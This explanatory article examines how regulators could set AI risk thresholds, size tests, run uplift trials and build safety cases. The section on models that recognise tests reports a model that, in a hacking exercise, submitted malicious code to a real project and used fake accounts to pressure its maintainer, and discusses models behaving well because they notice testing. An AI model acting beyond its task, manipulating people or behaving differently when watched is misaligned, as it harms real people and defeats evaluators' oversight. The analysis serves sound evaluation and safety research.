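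Drug trials are hard to hide, since hospitals, funders and statisticians take part in them. An AI developer can test a model in its own offices and may not record everything. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers. Development is easier to detect than testing, at least for the largest models, because training them takes huge data centres whose owners could report it.

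Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. Congress could fix several of these problems by requiring developers to register models and admit inspectors, but it can't produce a method for measuring the risks by passing a law.

### Why the list of uses never closes

Regulators judge most products against a purpose the company chose, but the user of a general-purpose model chooses the task each time. The intended use of a chatbot is therefore roughly "anything legal", which is too broad to test. A request to find security flaws in a program, for example, could come from the program's owner or from a thief, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two.

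A model can also become more capable after approval without any further training. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Suppose a model finds a certain kind of flaw in 2% of attempts. A tester who allows ten attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while a user who allows 200 attempts and can check the answers automatically has about a 98% chance.

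Some harms won't be on the tester's list. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify in advance how their systems might fail, but that this isn't possible for AI systems that work in open-ended environments. Researchers have compiled long catalogues of AI risks, but even these can be incomplete.

### Compute, capability or risk

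A threshold can limit the computing power used in training, what the model can do, or the harm it is likely to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three. The capability and risk limits in this table are invented examples.

| Quantity | Example of a threshold | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations, as in the EU AI Act | Choosing which models to examine | Only loosely related to harm |
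| Capability | Helps at most 5% more science graduates complete a dangerous task | Triggering safeguards or a halt | Ignores how many people would try |
| Risk | Adds at most 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a major attack | Deciding how much harm to accept | Nobody can estimate it reliably |

Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they do and how well their safeguards work. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter.

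*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but they disagreed about what else compute should decide. They also wanted several kinds of threshold with different purposes, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify them.

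The harm a model could do depends partly on its capabilities. If it can't help anyone make a weapon, it doesn't matter much how many people ask. If it can, the danger also depends on how many people would try, whether they can get past the safeguards, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can make a capability threshold too strict.

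A risk threshold limits the risk of harm, which is what society cares about. It can also express different dangers in the same unit. Without a common unit, a developer might unknowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from cyberattacks and a 1 in 10 chance from biological attacks. If the regulator sets the limit in advance, a developer can't wait to see its results before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

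Risk is also the hardest of the three to estimate reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and which targets are vulnerable. Developers that need a low estimate also have an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate.

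"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends a compromise in which the regulator or developer first sets a risk threshold, uses it to help choose a capability threshold, and then relies mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. It argues that, until risk estimates improve, they should inform decisions but not determine them.

A risk threshold must also specify which hazards and what period it covers. US regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Similarly, a threshold for AI-assisted biological attacks alone has to be stricter than one for AI-assisted attacks of every kind. A threshold that covers only 12 months would miss a weapon that takes two years to build.

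### From a risk limit to a capability limit

The regulator needs a risk model to convert one threshold into the other. A risk model sets out the steps from a capability to a harm and assigns a number to each. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose the regulator will let a model add at most 0.005 successful attacks of some kind per year, or one every 200 years. It breaks the attack down like this:

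> added attacks per year = attempts per year × share that use the model despite its safeguards × increase in success at the hardest technical step × chance that the rest of the attack works

Experts' best guesses are that there are 10 attempts a year, that 10% of them use the model, and that the rest of the attack has a 10% chance of working. The number of added attacks a year is then 0.1 (10 × 0.1 × 0.1) times the increase in the success rate at the technical step. To keep added attacks within 0.005 a year, that increase can be at most 5 percentage points. If 20% of people can complete the step without the model, no more than 25% may complete it with the model.

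A developer can test this claim with an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people complete a dangerous task or a related one. The regulator's limit then applies to something it can measure before release, rather than to the harm it hopes to prevent.

But the best guesses could be badly wrong. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that there are between 2 and 50 attempts a year, and 90% sure that each of the two percentages is between 2.5% and 40%. If their errors are independent, and overestimates and underestimates by any given factor are equally likely, the combined estimate is 90% likely to be within a factor of about 13 of the truth. A model exactly at the 5-point limit would then add between one attack every 2,500 years and one every 16. Each 90% here is the probability that a claim is true, based on the experts' judgment, and not the rate at which such ranges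 contain the true value.

The capability threshold therefore depends on how the regulator treats the doubt.

| What the regulator requires | Largest increase it can allow |
|---|---|
| The best guess of the added risk is within the limit | 5 percentage points |
| The average over all the possibilities is within the limit | 1.5 percentage points |
| A 95% probability that the added risk is within the limit | 0.4 percentage points |

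The second limit is stricter than the first because the experts' errors don't cancel out. If they underestimated the risk tenfold, that adds far more attacks than a tenfold overestimate would remove. A regulator that multiplies best guesses will therefore allow more harm on average than it intended, over three times as much in this example.

If the experts tend to err in the same direction on all three numbers, the third limit falls further, to about 0.06 points. Jackson and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence. A risk model with 5 estimates has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 has 45. Most current models assume that estimates are independent, usually without good reason.

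An increase of 0.4 points is also too small to test in practice, since an uplift study would need more than 100,000 people in each group. The regulator would do better to demand stronger safeguards. If the safeguards cut the share of attackers who can use the model from 10% to 1%, with the same relative uncertainty, every limit in the table rises tenfold, and the strictest rises from 0.4 to 4 points. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards work that well.

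### What real estimates look like

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did a conversion like this for the danger of an individual or very small group starting an epidemic. The assumed capability threshold is met if a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges that AI could help produce satisfactory attack plans.

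Righetti combined past cases, interviews, forecasts and comparisons with other fields into a six-parameter model. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic before any safeguards. The 90% ranges express the estimators' beliefs.

| Estimate | Baseline | With the assumed AI capabilities |
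|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers, median answers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The central estimates agree quite well, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently. The width of the ranges is a bigger problem. If a regulator set its limit at 1% a year, Righetti's best estimate would be at the limit, but the true figure could plausibly be almost seven times lower or 13 times higher.

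The relative increase in risk may be easier to estimate than the level of risk. Nobody knows how many people want to start an epidemic, but any error in that number affects the estimates both with and without AI, so it partly cancels out when we divide one by the other. The analysis probably supports "AI could make this several times more likely" better than it supports "the chance would stay below 1%", which is the kind of claim a risk threshold needs.

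*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage. Each estimates yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The paper links these factors to scores on two hacking benchmarks, so that a better score would raise the estimate.

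Nine security experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, then revised them after a workshop discussion. Each round required up to 50 estimates per person, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five different experts for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the real ones but much lower numbers for quantities such as damage. The real experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

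The AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, they fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline data, which excluded some of the worst outcomes. Approving a model because of that fall would be a mistake. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they hope publishing them will let experts see precisely where they disagree.

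Other researchers propose Bayesian networks that represent how attackers, defences and AI capabilities affect one another, instead of working through one attack at a time. These networks can handle related estimates better, but they need more estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on ten others could require 1,024 probabilities. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as defenders responding to new attacks. Jackson and colleagues see a further problem with any method that starts from the risk without AI, because as more attackers use AI, it becomes harder to find out how often they would have succeeded without it.

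Broader surveys give much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. As a group, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Most regulators would find that intolerable. But the estimates cover AI as a whole, and $100 billion in losses is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The estimates are a reason to regulate, but they can't be used to decide whether to approve a particular model.

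Fewer people have proposed an actual limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 1% chance of serious harm as possibly acceptable and 5% as possibly unacceptable, but only to illustrate how a scale might look. It proposes numerical limits where the data are good enough, as they may be for cyberattacks, then limits based on representative scenarios, and limits based on capabilities only as a last resort. According to Jackson and colleagues, a California law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold specifies the severity of the harm but not an acceptable probability.

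Copying a number from another industry won't settle what the threshold should be either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Safety margins and totals

Engineers rarely let a product operate at its limit. The EU's code of practice also asks AI developers for a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack one. A margin should cover capabilities that testers failed to bring out, improvements made after the test, and safeguards that people learn to get around.

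In the hypothetical example, the regulator might allow an increase of 5 points at the technical step. If better tools could raise the model's effect by half after release, and the test might have understated it by a sixth, the developer should have to show an increase of at most 2.8 points (5 / 1.5 / 1.2). Both corrections are still guesses, but stating them lets critics argue for different ones.

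Developers also tend to judge each danger separately. Suppose a developer accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five dangers. If the dangers are independent, the total yearly chance could be 4.9%, and if ten developers did the same, it could reach 39%. The real total would probably be lower, because the same attackers might use whichever model was available, but regulators can't estimate it by checking one danger and one model at a time.

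Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often leave out the total risk or don't explain how to calculate it. Harms are difficult to add up when one is measured in deaths, another in dollars and a third in lost privacy. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a model whose other risks are low. A sensible rule would block it, since a low risk of fraud doesn't protect anyone from a biological attack. The regulator could then also limit the total for harms measured in the same unit, such as deaths.

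### How developers word their thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests wording a threshold specifically enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Many developers' thresholds would probably not meet this standard.

The framework with the "uniquely enable" test, for example, covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). "Plausible" means someone can identify how the harm would happen and simulate it. This makes the threshold easier to test, but the framework excludes any harm that nobody has worked out how to simulate, however serious.

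Developers also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta's thresholds stop development or release, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's require particular safeguards. Two companies could therefore agree on what a model can do and still make different decisions.

Anthropic's biology thresholds show how one developer treats doubt. The lower threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

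A third possible verdict is that the evidence doesn't settle whether the model has reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a biology threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so. The difference is easy to see with a numerical threshold. Suppose the limit is a 5-point increase in an uplift study, and the results are reported with 95% confidence intervals.

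| Interval for the increase | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 7 to 15 points | Has reached the threshold |
| 0 to 8 points | Cannot rule it out |
| 0 to 3 points | Has not reached the threshold |

The middle result has a best estimate of 4 points, so a careless developer could report that the model was below the threshold. The regulator should instead use the upper bound, as with the caps on heart attacks, and treat a result of "cannot rule it out" the same as reaching the threshold.

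A developer may readily accept its model being treated as having reached a lower threshold, where the consequence is extra safeguards that might prove unnecessary. At a higher threshold, the consequence could be that it can't release the model at all. The developer then has much more to gain from concluding that the model has not reached the threshold, and outsiders have more reason to check how it came to that conclusion.

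### Narrowing the claim

No developer can show that a model is safe for every use, with every tool, forever. The regulator can instead approve a smaller claim.

A regulator could approve a model for named uses, as the FDA does for drugs. A company might get permission to offer its model for customer service and software development but not for laboratory work. This works best when the developer sells access to businesses and can check what they do. It works poorly for a public chatbot, because a user who wants help with a weapon can claim to be writing a novel. Doctors can also prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but they have training and can lose their licences. So the regulator would have to test foreseeable misuse as well as the named uses.

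A regulator could instead approve a fixed system, specifying the version of the model, its safeguards, the tools it can use and how much computing time it can spend on a request. Jackson and colleagues likewise prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interface, because risk doesn't come from the model alone. Any change beyond agreed limits would need a new test, as with the FDA's plans for updating device software. But customers can feed the model's answers into software the developer has never seen, so the tests would have to include the best scaffolds that outsiders could build, and the developer would have to watch for better ones.

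The regulator could also limit how long an approval lasts. Suppose tests find that a model increases success at the technical step by 3 points, the limit is 5, and outside improvements raise the model's effect by 10% a month. The effect would exceed the limit during the sixth month, so an approval should last no more than five. The rate of improvement is hard to predict, so the regulator should be able to end the approval early if a new tool suddenly increases the model's effect. Ending an approval doesn't undo help the model has already given, since people who learned a dangerous technique from it will still know it.

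These limits work best together. A regulator might be able to test a safety claim about one version of a model, run on the developer's own servers, with listed tools, for verified business customers, over the next six months. The claim "This model is safe" is too broad to test. The developer would have to give up some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model valuable, but could earn wider permission as evidence came in.

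If a model's weights are open, the developer no longer controls how it is used, with which tools or for how long, so the regulator can rely on almost no limits on these when it states a threshold. The regulator would have to judge the most dangerous version that anyone could reasonably build from the model, now or later.

Even the narrowest approval covers only the harms that someone thought to include. A regulator can reduce this problem by having outsiders look for new dangers and requiring developers to report surprises, but it can't quantify what they will miss. The approval should therefore name the harms that the developer tested for, so that nobody mistakes it for a finding that the model is safe in every other respect.

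## What testing a model can show, and how many tests it takes

Once a regulator has narrowed its claim to one version of a model and one kind of harm, the developer can run the model many times, count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. This is cheaper than testing a drug, because most tests need no patients. But a popular model gets so many requests that even a very low failure rate can produce many failures.

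### Three million tests for one in a million

By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. If the model gets a billion requests a day, a rate of one in a million still allows 1,000 failures a day. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, which is as many requests as the model gets in three days.

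The threshold also has to specify which requests the rate applies to. If only one request in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, and the model fails on one in a million of those, it would fail about once every ten days.

A developer can generate three million short answers fairly easily, but an expert who took five minutes to judge each one would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use another AI model as the grader. If the grader misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the developer needs 3.75 million clean results instead of three million. To make this adjustment, the developer has to measure how often the grader misses harmful answers, which is difficult with very few examples of them.

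Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, take longer to test. If each run lasts an hour, three million runs take about 340 years, or 12 to 13 days with 10,000 copies running at once. That is expensive but possible, unlike testing to the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft software.

### Related prompts and long lists of hazards

The rule of three counts independent tests. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a developer might write 1,000 prompts and sample ten answers to each. That gives 10,000 answers, but a prompt that fails to trick the model once will probably fail again. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt and m is the number of answers per prompt, the effective number of tests is

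> total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,800 independent tests. If none is harmful, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.17%, instead of the 0.03% it would be if all the answers were independent. Sampling more answers to the same prompts barely helps, because at this correlation 1,000 prompts can never give more information than 2,000 independent tests. Writing new prompts helps more, provided they don't all reword the same trick.

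The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures. The developer also can't estimate the correlation from those results, since they are all the same, and has to estimate it from an older model or from a harder test that produced failures.

Testing for many hazards raises the total further. Suppose the regulator wants upper bounds on 100 hazards that all hold together with 95% coverage. The simplest method divides the permitted 5% error equally, which leaves 0.05% for each hazard. If p is the failure rate to rule out, the tests needed per hazard rise from about 3/p to 7.6/p, because −ln(0.0005) is about 7.6. The table shows how many clean answers are needed to rule out a rate of one in a million.

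| What the developer tests | Clean answers needed in total |
|---|---|
| One hazard, independent prompts | 3 million |
| One hazard, ten answers per prompt, correlation 0.5 | 16.5 million |
| 100 hazards, independent prompts | 760 million |
| 100 hazards, ten answers per prompt, correlation 0.5 | 4.2 billion |

Whether the regulator needs the correction for many hazards depends on what it is deciding. Suppose it decides separately whether to approve each of 100 uses of a model, and the model's failure rate is exactly at the limit in all of them. Without the correction, about five would pass by luck, and the chance that at least one would pass is 99.4%. The correction lowers that chance to about 5%.

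If failing any one of the 100 tests blocks the whole release, the regulator can control false approvals without the correction. A model that exceeds one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however safe it is in other respects. The bigger problem is false rejection. A model ten times safer than the limit on every hazard would pass each uncorrected test 74% of the time, but it would almost never pass all 100. It would have to be nearly 3,000 times safer than the limit on every hazard to have a 90% chance of passing them all. A regulator with a long list of hazards therefore has to ask for larger tests and tolerate a few failures in each.

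### Users who search for failures

All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real requests. A developer can make this more likely by drawing prompts from its records of past use or from a small trial release. This should work reasonably well for accidents, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer, because next month's honest users will probably ask much the same things as this month's.

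Random sampling works badly when people are trying to make the model fail. Someone who tries 10,000 different prompts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then reuse it or post it online. Suppose the model gets a billion requests a day, 10,000 of them use the posted prompt, and it works half the time. The model now gives 5,000 harmful answers a day, five times the 1,000 that a rate of one in a million allows. Only one request in 100,000 uses the prompt, so a random sample of 10,000 requests would probably miss it.

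A regulator learns more about deliberate misuse from how hard it is to find a failure than from how often random prompts produce one. It could hire teams to attack the model. If 60 independent teams each searched for a week and found nothing, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed in a week would be 5%. But real attackers may have more time and can learn from each other's attempts.

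### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model might refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then answer it. A tester who samples only one response will probably see a refusal, and can't tell that prompt from one that would never work. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use differences in how likely prompts are to get a dangerous answer to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

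Researchers start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate this by sampling many answers to the prompt. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of that answer's text.

Most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues look at how the worst prompt's elicitation probability changes as the number of prompts grows. Define Q(n) so that only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n). Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to study floods, suggests that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it to larger n. In this invented example, −ln Q(n) halves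 with each tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the worst prompt works on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | About 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | About 1 in 7 |

A developer that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures. But the pattern implies that among 100,000 similar prompts, the most effective one would cause a failure about once in every seven attempts.

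The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's 2024 models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very wrong. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

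The method also worked for behaviour that nobody had tried to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of five percentage points. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

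The researchers' longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is a millionfold increase. They expect the pattern to continue, but checking that would take billions of prompts. They also assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt.

The method is probably more useful for warning of failures than for giving reassurance. If it predicts failures at the planned scale, the developer has good reason to fix the model before release, but if it predicts none, the regulator would still want a wide safety margin.

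### A trial with 153 novices

Each test of what people can do with a model needs a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift study of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study used materials chosen for safety and a virus that doesn't cause disease.

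The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants received goals but no laboratory instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

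The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so with AI, and five (6.6%) did so without it.

| Outcome | Difference with AI, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing the virus | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |

If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The first interval includes zero effect, but also an increase of 6.9 points, which would roughly double the success rate. The trial therefore cannot rule out an increase above the hypothetical 5-point limit used earlier. The interval's upper bound is below the 10-point increase that Righetti assumed, but the trial tested less experienced people on simpler, separate tasks.

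### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people completed all three.

In the group without AI, 6.6% of participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with this success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. The trial would therefore have missed such a rise nearly two times in three. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

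To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, using a two-sided test with a 5% error rate, a trial needs about 435 people per group, or 870 in total. That is nearly six times as many as took part. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. At the same cost per person, a trial with 870 people would cost about $11 million, although a larger trial could spread its fixed costs over more people.

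A regulator that uses a cap would instead want the upper bound to fall below a stated increase. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and the cap is a 5-point increase. If the model gives no help, the trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting the cap. If the model adds 2 points, which the cap allows, the trial needs about 980 per group for the same chance. Developers of slightly helpful models would therefore need much larger trials to avoid being wrongly rejected.

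After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that interval, and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The group with AI also got further through the steps of each task, even on tasks where no more of them finished than in the group without AI.

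This later analysis uses more of the data, so it is probably a better guide to the average effect than the nine completions. But the researchers chose it after seeing the results, and it gives only indirect evidence about finishing the whole sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports some confidence that there was no large effect and signs of modest help with individual tasks.

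Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A large uplift in a trial might therefore imply a smaller increase in the risk of an outbreak.

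Timing is another difficulty. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR's article, by one of the trial's senior authors, notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests on each model in between, but says this schedule makes sense only if the release is largely reversible.

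### Getting a model to show what it can do

The trial measured the models and their users together. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. If participants didn't know how to use the models well, the trial had weak elicitation, meaning it failed to bring out some of the models' abilities.

The evidence is mixed on whether practice, better prompting and better tools would make the models more helpful. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences, which better prompting may not have fixed. But METR points out that people may be slow to learn how to use AI, and that other companies can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

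A larger sample doesn't correct for weak elicitation. With 10,000 novices instead of 153, the confidence interval would be much narrower, but it would still be an estimate of how much the models helped people who had four hours of training. To learn what skilled users could achieve, the researchers would have to test them. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

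Testers can get a better idea of what a model could do for an attacker by removing restrictions, but this can also make the test itself dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Models that recognise tests

In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI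 says no real-world harm resulted.

If the runs were independent, nine in 43 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36% for how often the model would do this in the same test. The rate in ordinary use is much harder to estimate, because the model may have treated the test differently.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise for AISI in simulated conditions. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

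Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing the attacks as something the model would do only in a simulation. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since the model had been wrong about which people were real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed they were being tested. Only the first explanation should reassure a regulator.

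Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, but the model recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 provide evidence about unobserved behaviour, so the upper bound on the failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound on its failure rate when unobserved. Testers can't be sure what share it recognises, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

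The same doubt applies to other clean results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage. Before using such a result to approve a model, the regulator would need to know how many independent tests were run and how closely they resembled real work.

### Counting miles

Driverless cars are easier to judge because every mile they drive is another test of their safety. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an analysis of five metropolitan areas, Waymo found that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 82% fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

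Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If the estimate for human drivers is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. Luck can therefore account for very little of the overall reduction in injury crashes.

Deaths are much rarer. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below that level. Waymo has only recently driven that far in total. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also see limits in the data, because the cars have driven only on urban roads mapped in advance and the worst crashes are rare.

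A regulator that looks only at an average can also miss a local problem. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but in Austin their crash rate was higher.

General-purpose models have no unit of exposure as good as miles driven are for robotaxis. One request might ask for a recipe, while another starts an agent that works for eight hours with access to a company's files. Regulators can compare a robotaxi with human drivers in the same city, but they have no similar benchmark for everything people ask a chatbot to do. Many harmful uses of AI also tend to be less obvious than a crash, and they are more likely to be deliberate.

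Even Waymo could not have collected this evidence before putting its cars on the road. The company describes the mileage data as retrospective validation, and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

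## Safety cases: giving a level of confidence to an argument

A developer about to release a general-purpose model needs a safety case for much the same reason as Waymo. The developer has plenty of test results, but none shows by itself that the model is safe, so it needs an argument linking the results to that conclusion. The regulator then has to decide how far to trust the argument, which is harder than calculating an upper bound from a test.

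### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Safety cases come from high-hazard industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and that operators of offshore installations must now produce them. The regulator sets a goal, and the company argues that its design meets it. This approach suits AI quite well because nobody has yet written a standard for AI models as detailed as DO-178C is for aircraft software.

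The argument starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly, such as "releasing this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". The developer breaks it into subclaims until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. Every step relies on assumptions, for example that the subclaims cover all the ways the model could do harm, or that a test resembles the real task. A good safety case states these assumptions so that critics can examine them.

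Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three kinds. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't hack, because it failed a hacking test. A critic might have seen the model hack a real system, might suspect that the test was run badly, or might accept the result but doubt that the test is a good measure of real hacking ability.

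### A model that supposedly can't hack a power grid

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that its model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. This is an inability argument, which should hold even if the model had no safeguards. The example below follows the template, with invented numbers.

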